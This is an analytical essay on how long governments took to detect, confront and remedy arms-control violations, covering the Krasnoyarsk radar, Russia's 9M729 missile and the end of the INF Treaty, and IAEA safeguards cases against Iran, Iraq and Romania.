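Gorbachev promised unconditionally to dismantle the radar in a September 1989 letter to the new president, George H. W. Bush. Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming the same month and told him that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviets had chosen the site because it was convenient and saved money. The Soviet side announced in a joint statement, which the United Nations circulated, that it would dismantle the radar completely.

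Shevardnadze made the admission public on 23 October. He told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). In late May 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* cited an American source who said that evidence of demolition had appeared only in recent days.

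### How long each stage took

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and finding | July 1983 to 23 January 1984 | 6 months |
| Disclosure | 23 January 1984 | Same day as the formal finding |
| Private confrontation | July 1983 to September 1989 | 6 years 2 months |
| Persuading allies | Not needed | None |
| Formal body | Commission from 1983; treaty review of August 1988 | No settlement |
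| Choosing a measure | 23 January 1984 to August 1988 | 4 years 7 months |
| Carrying it out | August 1988 | Immediate |
| Effect | August 1988 to late May 1990 | 1 year 9 months |

The detection lag was several years. The American estimate of when construction began is too loose for a more exact figure.

Time to action was about five years and one month, if Reagan's refusal to conclude a strategic arms treaty counts as the first measure to penalise the Soviet Union. That choice is debatable because the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was far from ready in August 1988, and the two countries signed it only in July 1991, so the Soviet Union lost nothing immediately. But the refusal did put at risk a future agreement that Gorbachev wanted. An earlier date is hard to defend. American officials warned in 1985 that the radar would impede talks on space defences, but they kept negotiating.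 Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, can't count as a response because he announced it in March 1983, before the radar was discovered.

Time to remedy depends on what the remedy is:

| End date | Event | Time from July 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Construction stops | 4 years 3 months |
| December 1988 | Gorbachev confirms the word "dismantle" | 5 years 5 months |
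| September 1989 | Unconditional promise | 6 years 2 months |
| 23 October 1989 | Public admission | 6 years 3 months |
| Late May 1990 | Demolition visibly under way | 6 years 10 months |

Nitze and Timbie's two tests help choose between these dates. The halt kept the Soviet Union from gaining any early-warning capability, since the radar never operated. But a half-built radar still shortened the time needed to finish one, and only demolition could restore the lost warning time. By this stricter test, the remedy took at least six years and ten months, and longer if measured to the demolition of the last building.

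### What ended the dispute

The evidence was unusually good. Podvig and Woolf stress that both sides understood what the complaint was about, unlike in the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. Congressional visitors and commercial photographs then let outsiders check the facts. In the United States, prominent supporters of arms control also rejected the Soviet explanation. Together, these points help explain why the denial failed, but the main evidence had been available since 1983, so it cannot explain why the Soviets gave way in 1989.

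The link to START fits the timing better. Gorbachev wanted deep cuts in nuclear arms, and American officials told Soviet officials that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. The prospect of the United States formally declaring a breach also seems to have had some effect. Karpov made his offer in the same month that Reagan's advisers discussed such a declaration, and the Los Angeles Times reported that their discussion appeared to have prompted the offer. Before Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Soviet leaders had less interest in what the United States could withhold, and the same demands had achieved little.

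Stefanovich adds that Moscow gave up the radar largely to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, because an American withdrawal would have cleared the way for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A declaration of material breach would have given Washington legal grounds to suspend the treaty. But according to the State Department's *Preface* to its START documents, the Soviets also stopped making START conditional on an American promise not to withdraw in September 1989, so by then they were willing to accept some risk of withdrawal. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concludes from Soviet documents that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control negotiations.

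The programme did make the dispute more useful to both governments. When critics said its plans would wreck the treaty, the Reagan administration could reply that the Soviets were already violating it. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that some critics suspected the complaints were part of a plan to renegotiate the treaty to permit the programme. By conceding the violation, the Soviets removed an argument against a treaty that restrained American defences until the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

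### Whether the delay was tolerable

Rühle treats the case as proof that persistence works, because two American administrations refused every compromise and the Soviets gave in. Podvig and Woolf think the demand for complete demolition may have been too harsh, but that American firmness probably protected the ABM Treaty and helped secure ratification of the INF Treaty and START.

They also doubt that the radar mattered much militarily. They think it could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory, so the United States had no need to offset it. According to the article *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, Robert Gates of the CIA told a senator that such radars were large, fixed and "vulnerable to direct attack". Analysts disagreed, however, about how well this one would suit missile defence.

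Twenty senators made the opposite case to Reagan in 1988. They claimed the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar the United States had planned for its own nationwide defence in 1969. The inland site also reduced warning time by at least six minutes, which they thought made sense only if the Soviets meant to manage a missile defence from there. A simpler explanation, from the participants' account of the decision, is that the inland site was cheaper.

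The United States could repeat its demand for six years because the radar had little military value. The unfinished building gave the Soviet Union almost nothing in the meantime, and a single radar could not provide a nationwide defence. If the Soviets had been building interceptors and other radars at the same time, the warning time that the treaty was meant to provide could have run out while American officials were still discussing how to classify the violation.

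## Russia's 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

Unlike the direction the Krasnoyarsk radar faced, a cruise missile's range cannot be seen in a good photograph. When the United States accused Russia of building a missile that flew farther than the INF Treaty allowed, the two governments never agreed on the facts. The treaty collapsed in 2019, and Russia kept the missile.

### What the treaty banned

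Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. Ground-launched missiles of this range could strike with very little warning, and their launchers are easier to hide than ships or bombers. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

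Inspectors kept visiting former missile sites for another ten years and maintained a permanent watch outside one assembly plant in each country. That access ended in May 2001, leaving each side to monitor the other with only its national technical means. Podvig and Woolf point out that the negotiators had designed the inspections to confirm the destruction of 1980s missiles, so even continued inspections might not have established the range of a new missile.

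### How two legal-looking tests made a banned missile

The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can turn in flight or come down early, so one flight establishes only a lower bound on its range. As the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains, analysts also need estimates of the missile's weight and fuel.

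The treaty also made an exception for testing missiles designed to be launched from ships or aircraft. Either side could launch them from land, to any distance, if it used a fixed launcher reserved for tests.

American officials think Russia exploited this exception. The US Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, finally described the method publicly in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The long flights alone could look like tests of a naval weapon, and the short flights alone like tests of a permitted battlefield weapon. Coats thought Russia also expected its tests of legal cruise missiles at the same site to provide cover.

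The charge therefore depended on proof that both launchers had fired the same missile. Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence of this. The United States showed the evidence to some of its NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public.

Russia had wanted to leave the treaty for years. Senior Russian officials suggested in 2004 that both countries withdraw, according to testimony by the State Department's top arms control official (Thompson 2019, *The Future of Arms Control Post-Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). In 2007 Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia needed missiles the treaty banned to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, which the treaty did not bind. American intelligence agencies believe Russia had probably begun secretly developing the 9M729 by then.

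### When the first indication came

The tests began in 2008, but American officials say they did not recognise a violation until 2011. This three-year gap came up at a hearing in December 2015, published as the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs Committees' *One Year Later* (2016). Rose Gottemoeller, then the under secretary of state for arms control, testified that the government had "no information or indication in 2008" of a violation. When the chairman, Mike Rogers, read out a recent newspaper interview in which she appeared to say that Russia had been testing a banned missile since 2008, she replied that the newspaper had got it wrong. Analysts had seen a cruise missile in 2008, she said, but it could have been a legal naval or air-launched one, and only later tests showed it was ground-launched.

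If she was right that the earlier evidence did not yet point to a violation, the first indication came in 2011. The Congressional Research Service leans towards 2008, saying that Coats's timeline confirmed press reports of American concern that early. But Coats said only that the tests began in the "late 2000's", not when analysts became suspicious. The 2011 date is better supported, though it also makes the officials who supplied it look better, because it takes three years off their response time.

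### From suspicion to withdrawal

The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011 and first raised them with Russia in May 2013. It briefed a NATO committee in January 2014. On 30 January, a State Department spokeswoman said that officials were still reviewing whether Russia had violated the treaty, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The State Department published its finding in late July 2014, and President Obama wrote to President Putin about it. Earlier that month, a House subcommittee had held a hearing on the violation, with a title that included Iklé's old question, "After Detection—What?" The published finding did not name the missile. Outside experts spent the next few years guessing which one it was, and several guessed wrong.

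Either side could request a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the INF Treaty's forum for compliance disputes. According to *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016), the United States called a session for 15 and 16 November 2016, the commission's first in 13 years. By then American officials believed that Russia was building more missiles than it needed for tests. Russia reportedly deployed the first operational unit in December 2016, and a senior American general confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017.

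The Trump administration spent most of 2017 reviewing its options. It publicly identified the missile in late November and announced its response on 8 December. The United States would keep talking to Russia, study a ground-launched missile of its own without breaking the treaty, and take economic measures against the organisations that had developed and built the 9M729. The military and economic measures would stop if Russia returned to compliance.

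On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. NATO allies led by Germany pressed for one more attempt at diplomacy, according to *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. On 4 December the allies joined the United States in declaring Russia in material breach, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. The treaty ended six months later, on 2 August.

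| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 2008 to 2011 | About 3 years |
| Internal finding | 2011 to July 2014 | 2½ to 3½ years |
| Disclosure | July 2014 (the charge) to 30 November 2018 (the test method) | 4 years 4 months |
| Private confrontation | May 2013 to January 2019 | 5 years 8 months, no settlement |
| Persuading allies | January 2014 to 4 December 2018 | Almost 5 years |
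| Formal body | November 2016 and December 2017 | No settlement |
| Choosing a measure | July 2014 to 8 December 2017 | 3 years 4 months |
| Carrying it out | 8 December 2017 to 2 August 2019 | 1 year 8 months |
| Effect | None so far | Open |

The detection lag was about three years if the violation began with the 2008 tests. Counting to the response of December 2017, the time to action was six to seven years from 2011, or nine to ten if the first indication came in 2008. Treating that response as action is generous, because its military part began as a review of concepts and the administration announced the economic measures without showing that they cost Russia much. If withdrawal was the first real measure, the time to action was at least seven and a half years.

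It is reasonable to end the response window at deployment, because that gave Russia a usable weapon. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, five to six years after the first indication of a violation and 29 months after the public finding. The first measures in response came a year after deployment.

### Russia's denial and counter-charges

Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). After the United States named it, Russia acknowledged a missile called the 9M729 but said it was an improved version of one for the Iskander, a short-range mobile system. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that when Russia flew it to its maximum range in September 2017, it covered less than 480 kilometres. Coats said Russia still refused to answer questions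 about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

Russia made three accusations of its own. Two of them, about target missiles and drones, dated from 2000 and 2001, long before the 9M729 dispute.

- **Target missiles.** The United States tested its missile defences against rockets that flew about as far as banned missiles. American officials answered that the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research, including as targets, and that these had never carried weapons.
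- **Armed drones.** Russia said that long-range drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. American officials answered that a drone releases its weapons and flies home, like an aircraft.
- **MK-41 launchers.** American warships use the MK-41 to fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly well over 500 kilometres. The United States installed a version on land in Romania for missile defence, and the site became operational in May 2016. Russia said that it could fire Tomahawks too.

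The launcher complaint was the most serious. American officials said that the land version lacked the software and fire-control equipment for Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service thinks the treaty's wording favours the United States, because a launcher broke the rules only if it fired a ground-launched cruise missile, and the Tomahawk was a naval one. But it calls the definitions "somewhat circular", and the treaty did not require any visible difference between the land and ship versions. Russia could not check the software by satellite, and the United States had the same problem with the 9M729's range.

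On 15 January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy every missile and launcher. Thompson, who led the American delegation, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. Her objection had merit, because Russia could shorten the missile's range in a test by only partly filling its fuel tank. But the refusal left Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania unresolved. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, but NATO governments stayed away.

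### What took the time

Interpretation was slow because no single test proved the violation. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this may partly explain why the Obama administration never published a "smoking gun".

The United States was then slow to disclose what it knew because it wanted to protect its sources. Coats said Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the United States had caught it, and a congressman at the 2015 hearing had the same worry. American officials said they had given Russia the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved, which was "more than enough" to identify the missile. Podvig and Woolf agree that Russia almost certainly knew which missile the officials meant, but they also criticise the American approach as piecemeal and opaque. The United States did not formally name the missile or explain the violation, which made it easier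 for Russia to keep denying everything. When the United States named the missile in 2017, Russia soon had to admit that it existed. An earlier announcement might have brought that admission sooner, but Russia would probably still have gone on to make the same denial about the missile's range.

The Obama administration also hoped that Russia would quietly correct the violation. Gottemoeller told Congress in 2015 that exposure had already imposed "significant costs", because deploying the missile would confirm to the world that Russia was cheating. Russia deployed it a year later. According to Podvig and Woolf, the administration would discuss how Russia could return to compliance only if Russia first admitted the violation, even as an inadvertent one, and Russian leaders would not admit it.

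The same condition kept the Special Verification Commission from meeting. Gottemoeller said that she would gladly call a session if she had "some inkling" that Russia would acknowledge the missile. She added that a meeting was more complicated because other former Soviet republics belonged to the treaty. The commission was the forum for disputed facts, so waiting for an admission before using it made little sense. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the United States had gone to the equivalent commission within months.

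The United States also had other dealings with Russia that may have discouraged it from responding sooner. Two senators asked in 2014 whether officials had kept quiet to protect New START, but the Senate debated that treaty in 2010, so this cannot be the explanation if the first indication of a violation came in 2011. Later, however, the two countries were negotiating with Iran and removing Syria's chemical weapons, and the United States relied on Russian RD-180 rocket engines to launch satellites.

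Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 made Washington more willing to confront Moscow but did not lead to a response to the missile. In December 2014 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, warned that the United States would eventually have to act if Russia did not engage, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The military had already assessed the threat, and officials were reviewing three kinds of response. A year later McKeon described new equipment, exercises and air defences for Europe. These measures responded to Russia's behaviour as a whole, and he said the United States would make the investments whether or not Russia returned to compliance. Rogers feared that the response to the missile would "blend" into everything else. Such investments may reduce the value of a violation, but they give the violator no reason to stop if they continue regardless of what it does.

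Finally, the violation did not seem urgent. Secretary of Defense James Mattis said in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he thought it endangered allies and weakened arms control in general.

### Whether withdrawal was an effective response

Thompson defended withdrawal by arguing that the treaty restrained only the side that obeyed it. If the United States had stayed, she said, other governments would have learned that cheating had no real consequences. She also stressed NATO's unanimous support for the decision, which was an achievement because the allies had earlier wanted the United States to remain in the treaty.

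Withdrawal was a weak punishment because Russia had itself proposed in 2004 that both countries leave the treaty, and the United States gave it much the same outcome 15 years later. At the 2015 hearing, Representative William Keating had warned that withdrawal would let Russia test and deploy the missiles legally. The Arms Control Association (2019) collected reactions to the treaty's end, including one that Trump had "played into Putin's hands". Representative Kevin McCarthy thought less was lost, because he believed Russia had never abided by the treaty.

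Withdrawal makes more sense on Coats's account. He believed Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while secretly building its own force. If so, Russia gained partly from American restraint, and withdrawal could end that part of the gain, but only if the United States then built missiles the treaty had banned and found somewhere to base them.

In the 2018 defence act, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to begin developing a mobile ground-launched missile, but Thompson said in May 2019 that the United States was "not in a position to immediately field" one. NATO did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe and instead considered more exercises, surveillance, air defences and conventional forces. South Korea said in August 2019 that it had no plans to host American missiles.

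The United States may not have needed such missiles. McKeon testified in 2015 that it had an "ample supply" of cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. If those were enough to offset the 9M729, the United States could have stayed in the treaty. Otherwise, it withdrew years before the new missiles were ready. Leaving a treaty is also one of the restorative measures that Iklé thought too weak to deter a violator on their own.

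Russia had fielded several battalions of the missiles by late 2018, and it kept them after the United States withdrew from the treaty. The withdrawal ended the violation only in law, because Russia cannot break a treaty that is no longer in force. If that counted as a remedy, any government could fix a violation by leaving the treaty.

The US refusal to conclude new arms treaties had helped to end the Krasnoyarsk dispute, but the same penalty was of little use this time because Russian leaders were no longer willing to hold serious arms control talks with the Obama administration.

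### The missile in use

Russia has since fired the 9M729 in combat. Ukrainian officials say Russia launched the missile at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025, according to a February 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. A Ukrainian law enforcement source said Russia fired at least four more on 17 February 2026.

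Ukrainian prosecutors said that one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025 and hit a house near Lviv, killing five civilians. That is two and a half times the 480-kilometre maximum range that Ryabkov claimed in 2018. The figure comes from a country at war with Russia, and Reuters could not verify where or when its sources had photographed the debris. But analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought the fragments very probably came from a 9M729, and an independent missile expert reached a similar conclusion. The flight makes Russia's stated range much harder to believe, although it does not prove what Russia tested before 2015, since engineers could have changed the missile later.

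Russia has also twice attacked Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile that the INF Treaty would have banned. In August 2025, Russia said it would no longer limit where it deployed nuclear-capable intermediate-range missiles.

About fifteen years after the first indication of the violation, it still has not been remedied. Russia has not given up the 9M729, and its opponents have not offset the advantage the missile gives Russia. In early 2026, several European members of NATO were still trying to buy or develop their own long-range weapons to narrow the gap.

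## How an IAEA finding reaches the Security Council, and how long it takes

In the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, the country that alleged the violation also judged whether it had occurred. Safeguards cases go instead to the IAEA's Board and then to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Even so, more than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002 and the first UN sanctions. A second case against Iran, which began in 2019, took more than seven years just to reach the Council.

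### The steps and their deadlines

A case often starts with a small discrepancy, such as uranium traces at a place the state never declared. Inspectors then ask the state to explain. The safeguards system includes several steps for seeking clarification and for taking concerns to the Board, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR 2020).

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors must report any noncompliance to the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy "forthwith" any noncompliance the Board finds, and it must report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the Board can take its steps one after another or all at once.

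| Step | Deadline | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors ask the state to explain | None in the Statute | Nobody, but the state can stall |
| Director General informs the Board | "Thereupon", with no number of days | Nobody |
| Board votes on noncompliance | None | A majority of those voting |
| Board reports to the Council | Mandatory, but with no date | A majority of those voting, in practice |
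| Council puts the matter on its agenda | None | Seven of its 15 members; no veto |
| Council issues a presidential statement | None | Any member, because all must agree |
| Council makes a binding demand or imposes sanctions | None, unless the Council sets one | Any of the five permanent members |

The duty to report begins only when the Board has made a finding, and the Statute sets no deadline for voting on one. Governments that want more time can therefore criticise a state's "breaches" without using the word "noncompliance". They can also make the finding and postpone the report.

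No state has a veto on the Board, and abstentions do not count against a resolution. The Board normally meets five times a year, so a finding that misses one meeting can wait up to three months for the next, unless the Board calls a special session. The Board's own penalties are weak. It can cut off the agency's technical assistance to the violating state, ask for equipment back, or recommend that the IAEA's members suspend the state's privileges by a two-thirds vote.

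The Board may report a state even if inspectors have not proved that it is building a bomb. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it is enough that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. According to an older IAEA account of safeguards, the Board needs only to satisfy itself that there is "a case to answer".

### Iran, 2002 to 2006

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including a uranium enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and the machines that do this can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Other governments may have known about Natanz earlier, so the first indication came no later than August 2002.

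Building the plant in secret was not itself a violation, because at the time Iran had to declare a new facility only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. But it was hard to believe that Iranian engineers had developed the machines for such a large plant without testing them on uranium, and Iran had declared no such tests. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Natanz in February 2003. That September the Board gave Iran until the end of October to disclose everything.

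ElBaradei's report of 10 November 2003 listed the breaches. Iran had imported uranium without declaring it, tested centrifuges with it, worked on laser enrichment and separated a small amount of plutonium. *Decision Time on Iran* (Goldschmidt, 2005) describes an 18-year pattern of noncompliance, which would mean that detection took about 17 years. ElBaradei also wrote that he had found no evidence so far of a weapons programme, which gave cautious governments a reason to wait.

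By then Britain, France and Germany had opened their own negotiations. In a joint statement with the three foreign ministers on 21 October 2003, Iran promised to suspend enrichment, cooperate with the agency and sign an agreement allowing more intrusive inspections, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Addressing Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2003). In November the Board deplored Iran's breaches but did not find Iran in noncompliance. The Europeans negotiated a broader suspension in November 2004. It broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted its plant at Isfahan, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich.

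| Date | Event | Time since August 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2003 | Director General reports the breaches | 1 year 3 months |
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds noncompliance | 3 years 1 month |
| 4 February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Council | 3 years 6 months |
| 29 March 2006 | Council issues a statement | 3 years 7 months |
| 31 July 2006 | Council makes its first binding demand | 3 years 11 months |
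| 23 December 2006 | Council imposes its first sanctions | 4 years 4 months |

The longest gap, more than 22 months, was between the report of the breaches and the finding. Inspectors kept learning more during this time, but the breaches listed in November 2003 would already have supported a finding.

After receiving the case, the Security Council set its own deadlines. In March it asked ElBaradei to report back in 30 days, and in July it gave Iran until 31 August to suspend enrichment. Iran ignored the demand. The Council did not impose sanctions until almost four months after that deadline, largely because Russia and China wanted milder measures. The sanctions banned supplies for Iran's enrichment and missile programmes and froze the assets of a short list of people and organisations.

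The time to action, measured to those sanctions, was four years and four months. The sanctions are a more defensible end point than the much earlier suspension of 2003, which offset some of Iran's gain but which Iran could end whenever it liked, and did. In April 2006, eight months before the sanctions, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade. The sanctions therefore came too late if the response window closed when Iran learned to enrich, but were still within the window if it closes only when Iran has a weapon.

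The time to remedy Iran's violations is also still unknown, because the 2015 nuclear deal limited its programme for only a few years.

### Why the Board waited

Supporters of negotiation had good reasons in 2003. North Korea had announced in January that it was leaving the NPT, and a rushed referral might have led Iran to do the same. This fear lasted until at least September 2005, when the American ambassador to the IAEA complained that Iran was threatening to withdraw, in a speech reported in Scoop's *U.S. Believes It Is Time To Report Iran to Security Council*. The European talks also produced an immediate pause in enrichment and better access for inspectors, whereas the Council might have argued for months and then done nothing.

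Waiting also won the votes of Russia and China. Both abstained on the September 2005 finding of noncompliance, but voted to report Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after Iran had broken the agency's seals at Natanz. If they had not changed their positions, one of them would probably have vetoed the sanctions of December 2006.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, thought the Board had waited long enough to report Iran to the Security Council. He described the November 2003 bargain as, in effect, a "quid pro quo" in which the Board held off reporting Iran as long as Iran suspended its most sensitive work. When Iran ended the suspension in August 2005, the Board no longer had a reason to wait.

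Goldschmidt's other complaint was that inspectors lacked the powers to finish their investigation. After two years of work, he wrote, they still could not explain all the enriched uranium particles they had found or confirm Iran's claim that it had received designs for a more advanced centrifuge in 1995 and done nothing with them until 2002. Only the Security Council could give the inspectors wider authority, so until the case was referred, Iran could keep its records and staff out of their reach. At a press conference in January 2006, reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *Goldschmidt and Perkovich On Iran* (2006), he proposed that the Council commit in advance to giving inspectors more authority whenever the IAEA found a state in noncompliance and requested it.

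Delay can reward concealment in another way, because a state that has hidden its work for 18 years has something to trade when inspectors catch it. Iran obtained a postponement by pausing activities it had developed partly through its violations, while a state that had obeyed the rules would have had nothing comparable to offer.

Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiators. He later told Iranian officials that the country had kept installing equipment at Isfahan while he talked to the Europeans. The suspension slowed enrichment at Natanz, but Iran used the time to finish the Isfahan plant that would supply Natanz.

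Goldschmidt was also right that the remaining questions would not resolve themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran and the agency agreed in August 2007 on a plan to answer them, but the agency did not issue its final assessment of the programme's possible military side until December 2015. By then the matter had been before the Council for almost ten years, so referral alone did not resolve the questions either.

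On balance, the first postponement was easier to justify than the later ones. In November 2003 Iran had agreed to a pause in enrichment work that inspectors could check, and a divided Security Council probably would not have achieved more. By August 2005 Iran had resumed some of the work it had paused, yet the Board took another six months to report Iran to the Council.

### Iraq in 1991 and Romania in 1992

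The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards noncompliance up to 2022. The first two, Iraq's and Romania's, reached the Security Council much faster than Iran's, for reasons that had little to do with the IAEA's procedure.

Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme for most of the 1980s while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA Statute sets no fixed deadlines, but the Council's resolution of 3 April gave Iraq 15 days to declare its nuclear material and weapons work, and gave the IAEA 45 days to plan their removal or destruction.

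Iraq at first declared nothing of importance. Inspectors arrived in May, and in late June a team photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programme on 7 July. On 18 July the Board found that Iraq was in noncompliance and, at the same meeting, reported it to the Council. The Council condemned Iraq on 15 August, about three months after the first inspection.

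The Council had imposed a trade embargo in August 1990 over the invasion of Kuwait, so it could keep that in place without having to agree on a new penalty. It had also given inspectors far more authority than they had in Iran, and no permanent member was protecting Iraq. The time to action was therefore close to zero, but only because the slow steps of persuading allies and choosing measures had already been taken in response to a war. The detection lag was still almost a decade. That failure led the IAEA's members to conclude that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material as well as count what states declared.

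After Romania's communist dictatorship fell, the new government asked the IAEA to inspect the country's nuclear sites. In 1992 the agency confirmed that scientists had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. The Board reported this to the Council that June for information only, and the Council took no action.

The Romanian case is a poor guide to how long the procedure takes when a state resists, because nobody had a reason to slow it down. The government admitted the facts and could blame its predecessor, as Yeltsin did that year over the Soviet germ weapons programme. The amount of nuclear material was also far too small for a weapon.

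### The finding of June 2025

The second case against Iran concerned uranium particles at places Iran had not declared, which inspectors had been asking about since 2019. By 2025 they had concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had stored leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it, and the agency did not know where it had gone.

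The Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 urging Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 it adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), a resolution finding that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 constitute noncompliance. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding came about six years after the agency's first questions.

The Board again postponed the report to the Security Council. In the resolution, the Board said it "will address the timing and content of the report" later, much as it had in September 2005. It also expressed support for the talks then under way between the United States and Iran.

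Israel attacked Iran the next day, 13 June. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The fighting lasted 12 days.

Recording the attack as a one-day response would be a mistake, because Israel could not have planned the opening of a 12-day air campaign overnight. There were also signs of an attack before the vote. An Associated Press report published by PBS on the day of the finding noted that President Trump had already warned of Israeli or American air strikes if the talks failed. Some American personnel and their families had begun leaving the region.

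Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was growing quickly, and the talks, due to resume in Oman that Sunday, had not produced a deal. Both facts gave Western governments a reason to press for a finding and Israel a reason to strike. The finding dealt mainly with undeclared work from decades earlier, while the attack hit plants that Iran had declared and was still using. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, more than eight months after the finding and without a new finding.

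The vote may still have influenced the timing of the attack. Israeli leaders could have waited for it, hoping it would soften criticism. Showing this would require records from before 12 June in which Israeli officials tied the date of the attack to the Board's decision.

### From the finding to the Council

The strikes ended most inspections. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, mainly the Bushehr power reactor, but none of the bombed ones.

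On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Iran announced that it would suspend this arrangement after the snapback clause of the 2015 deal restored earlier UN sanctions on 28 September. It formally cancelled the arrangement in November, after the IAEA Board demanded information about its enriched uranium (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Supporters of negotiation could fairly cite this as an example of pressure making matters worse, though no inspector had reached a bombed site under the arrangement.

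On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Their first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and attacks again hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

The Board postponed its report on Iran five times, in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The four governments that finally proposed reporting said in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that each delay was meant to let Iran "choose a different path". They conceded that the delays had not improved Iran's cooperation. They also called reporting a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute, which implies that the Board had repeatedly put off a legal duty.

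The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. This was 454 days after the finding, compared with 133 days in 2005 and 2006. Russia and China, which can both veto sanctions, had voted to report Iran in 2006. This time both voted against, as they had on the finding itself, so the longer delay had not won their support. The Board also received no verifiable pause in return for waiting, and inspectors had less access at the end of the delay than at the beginning.

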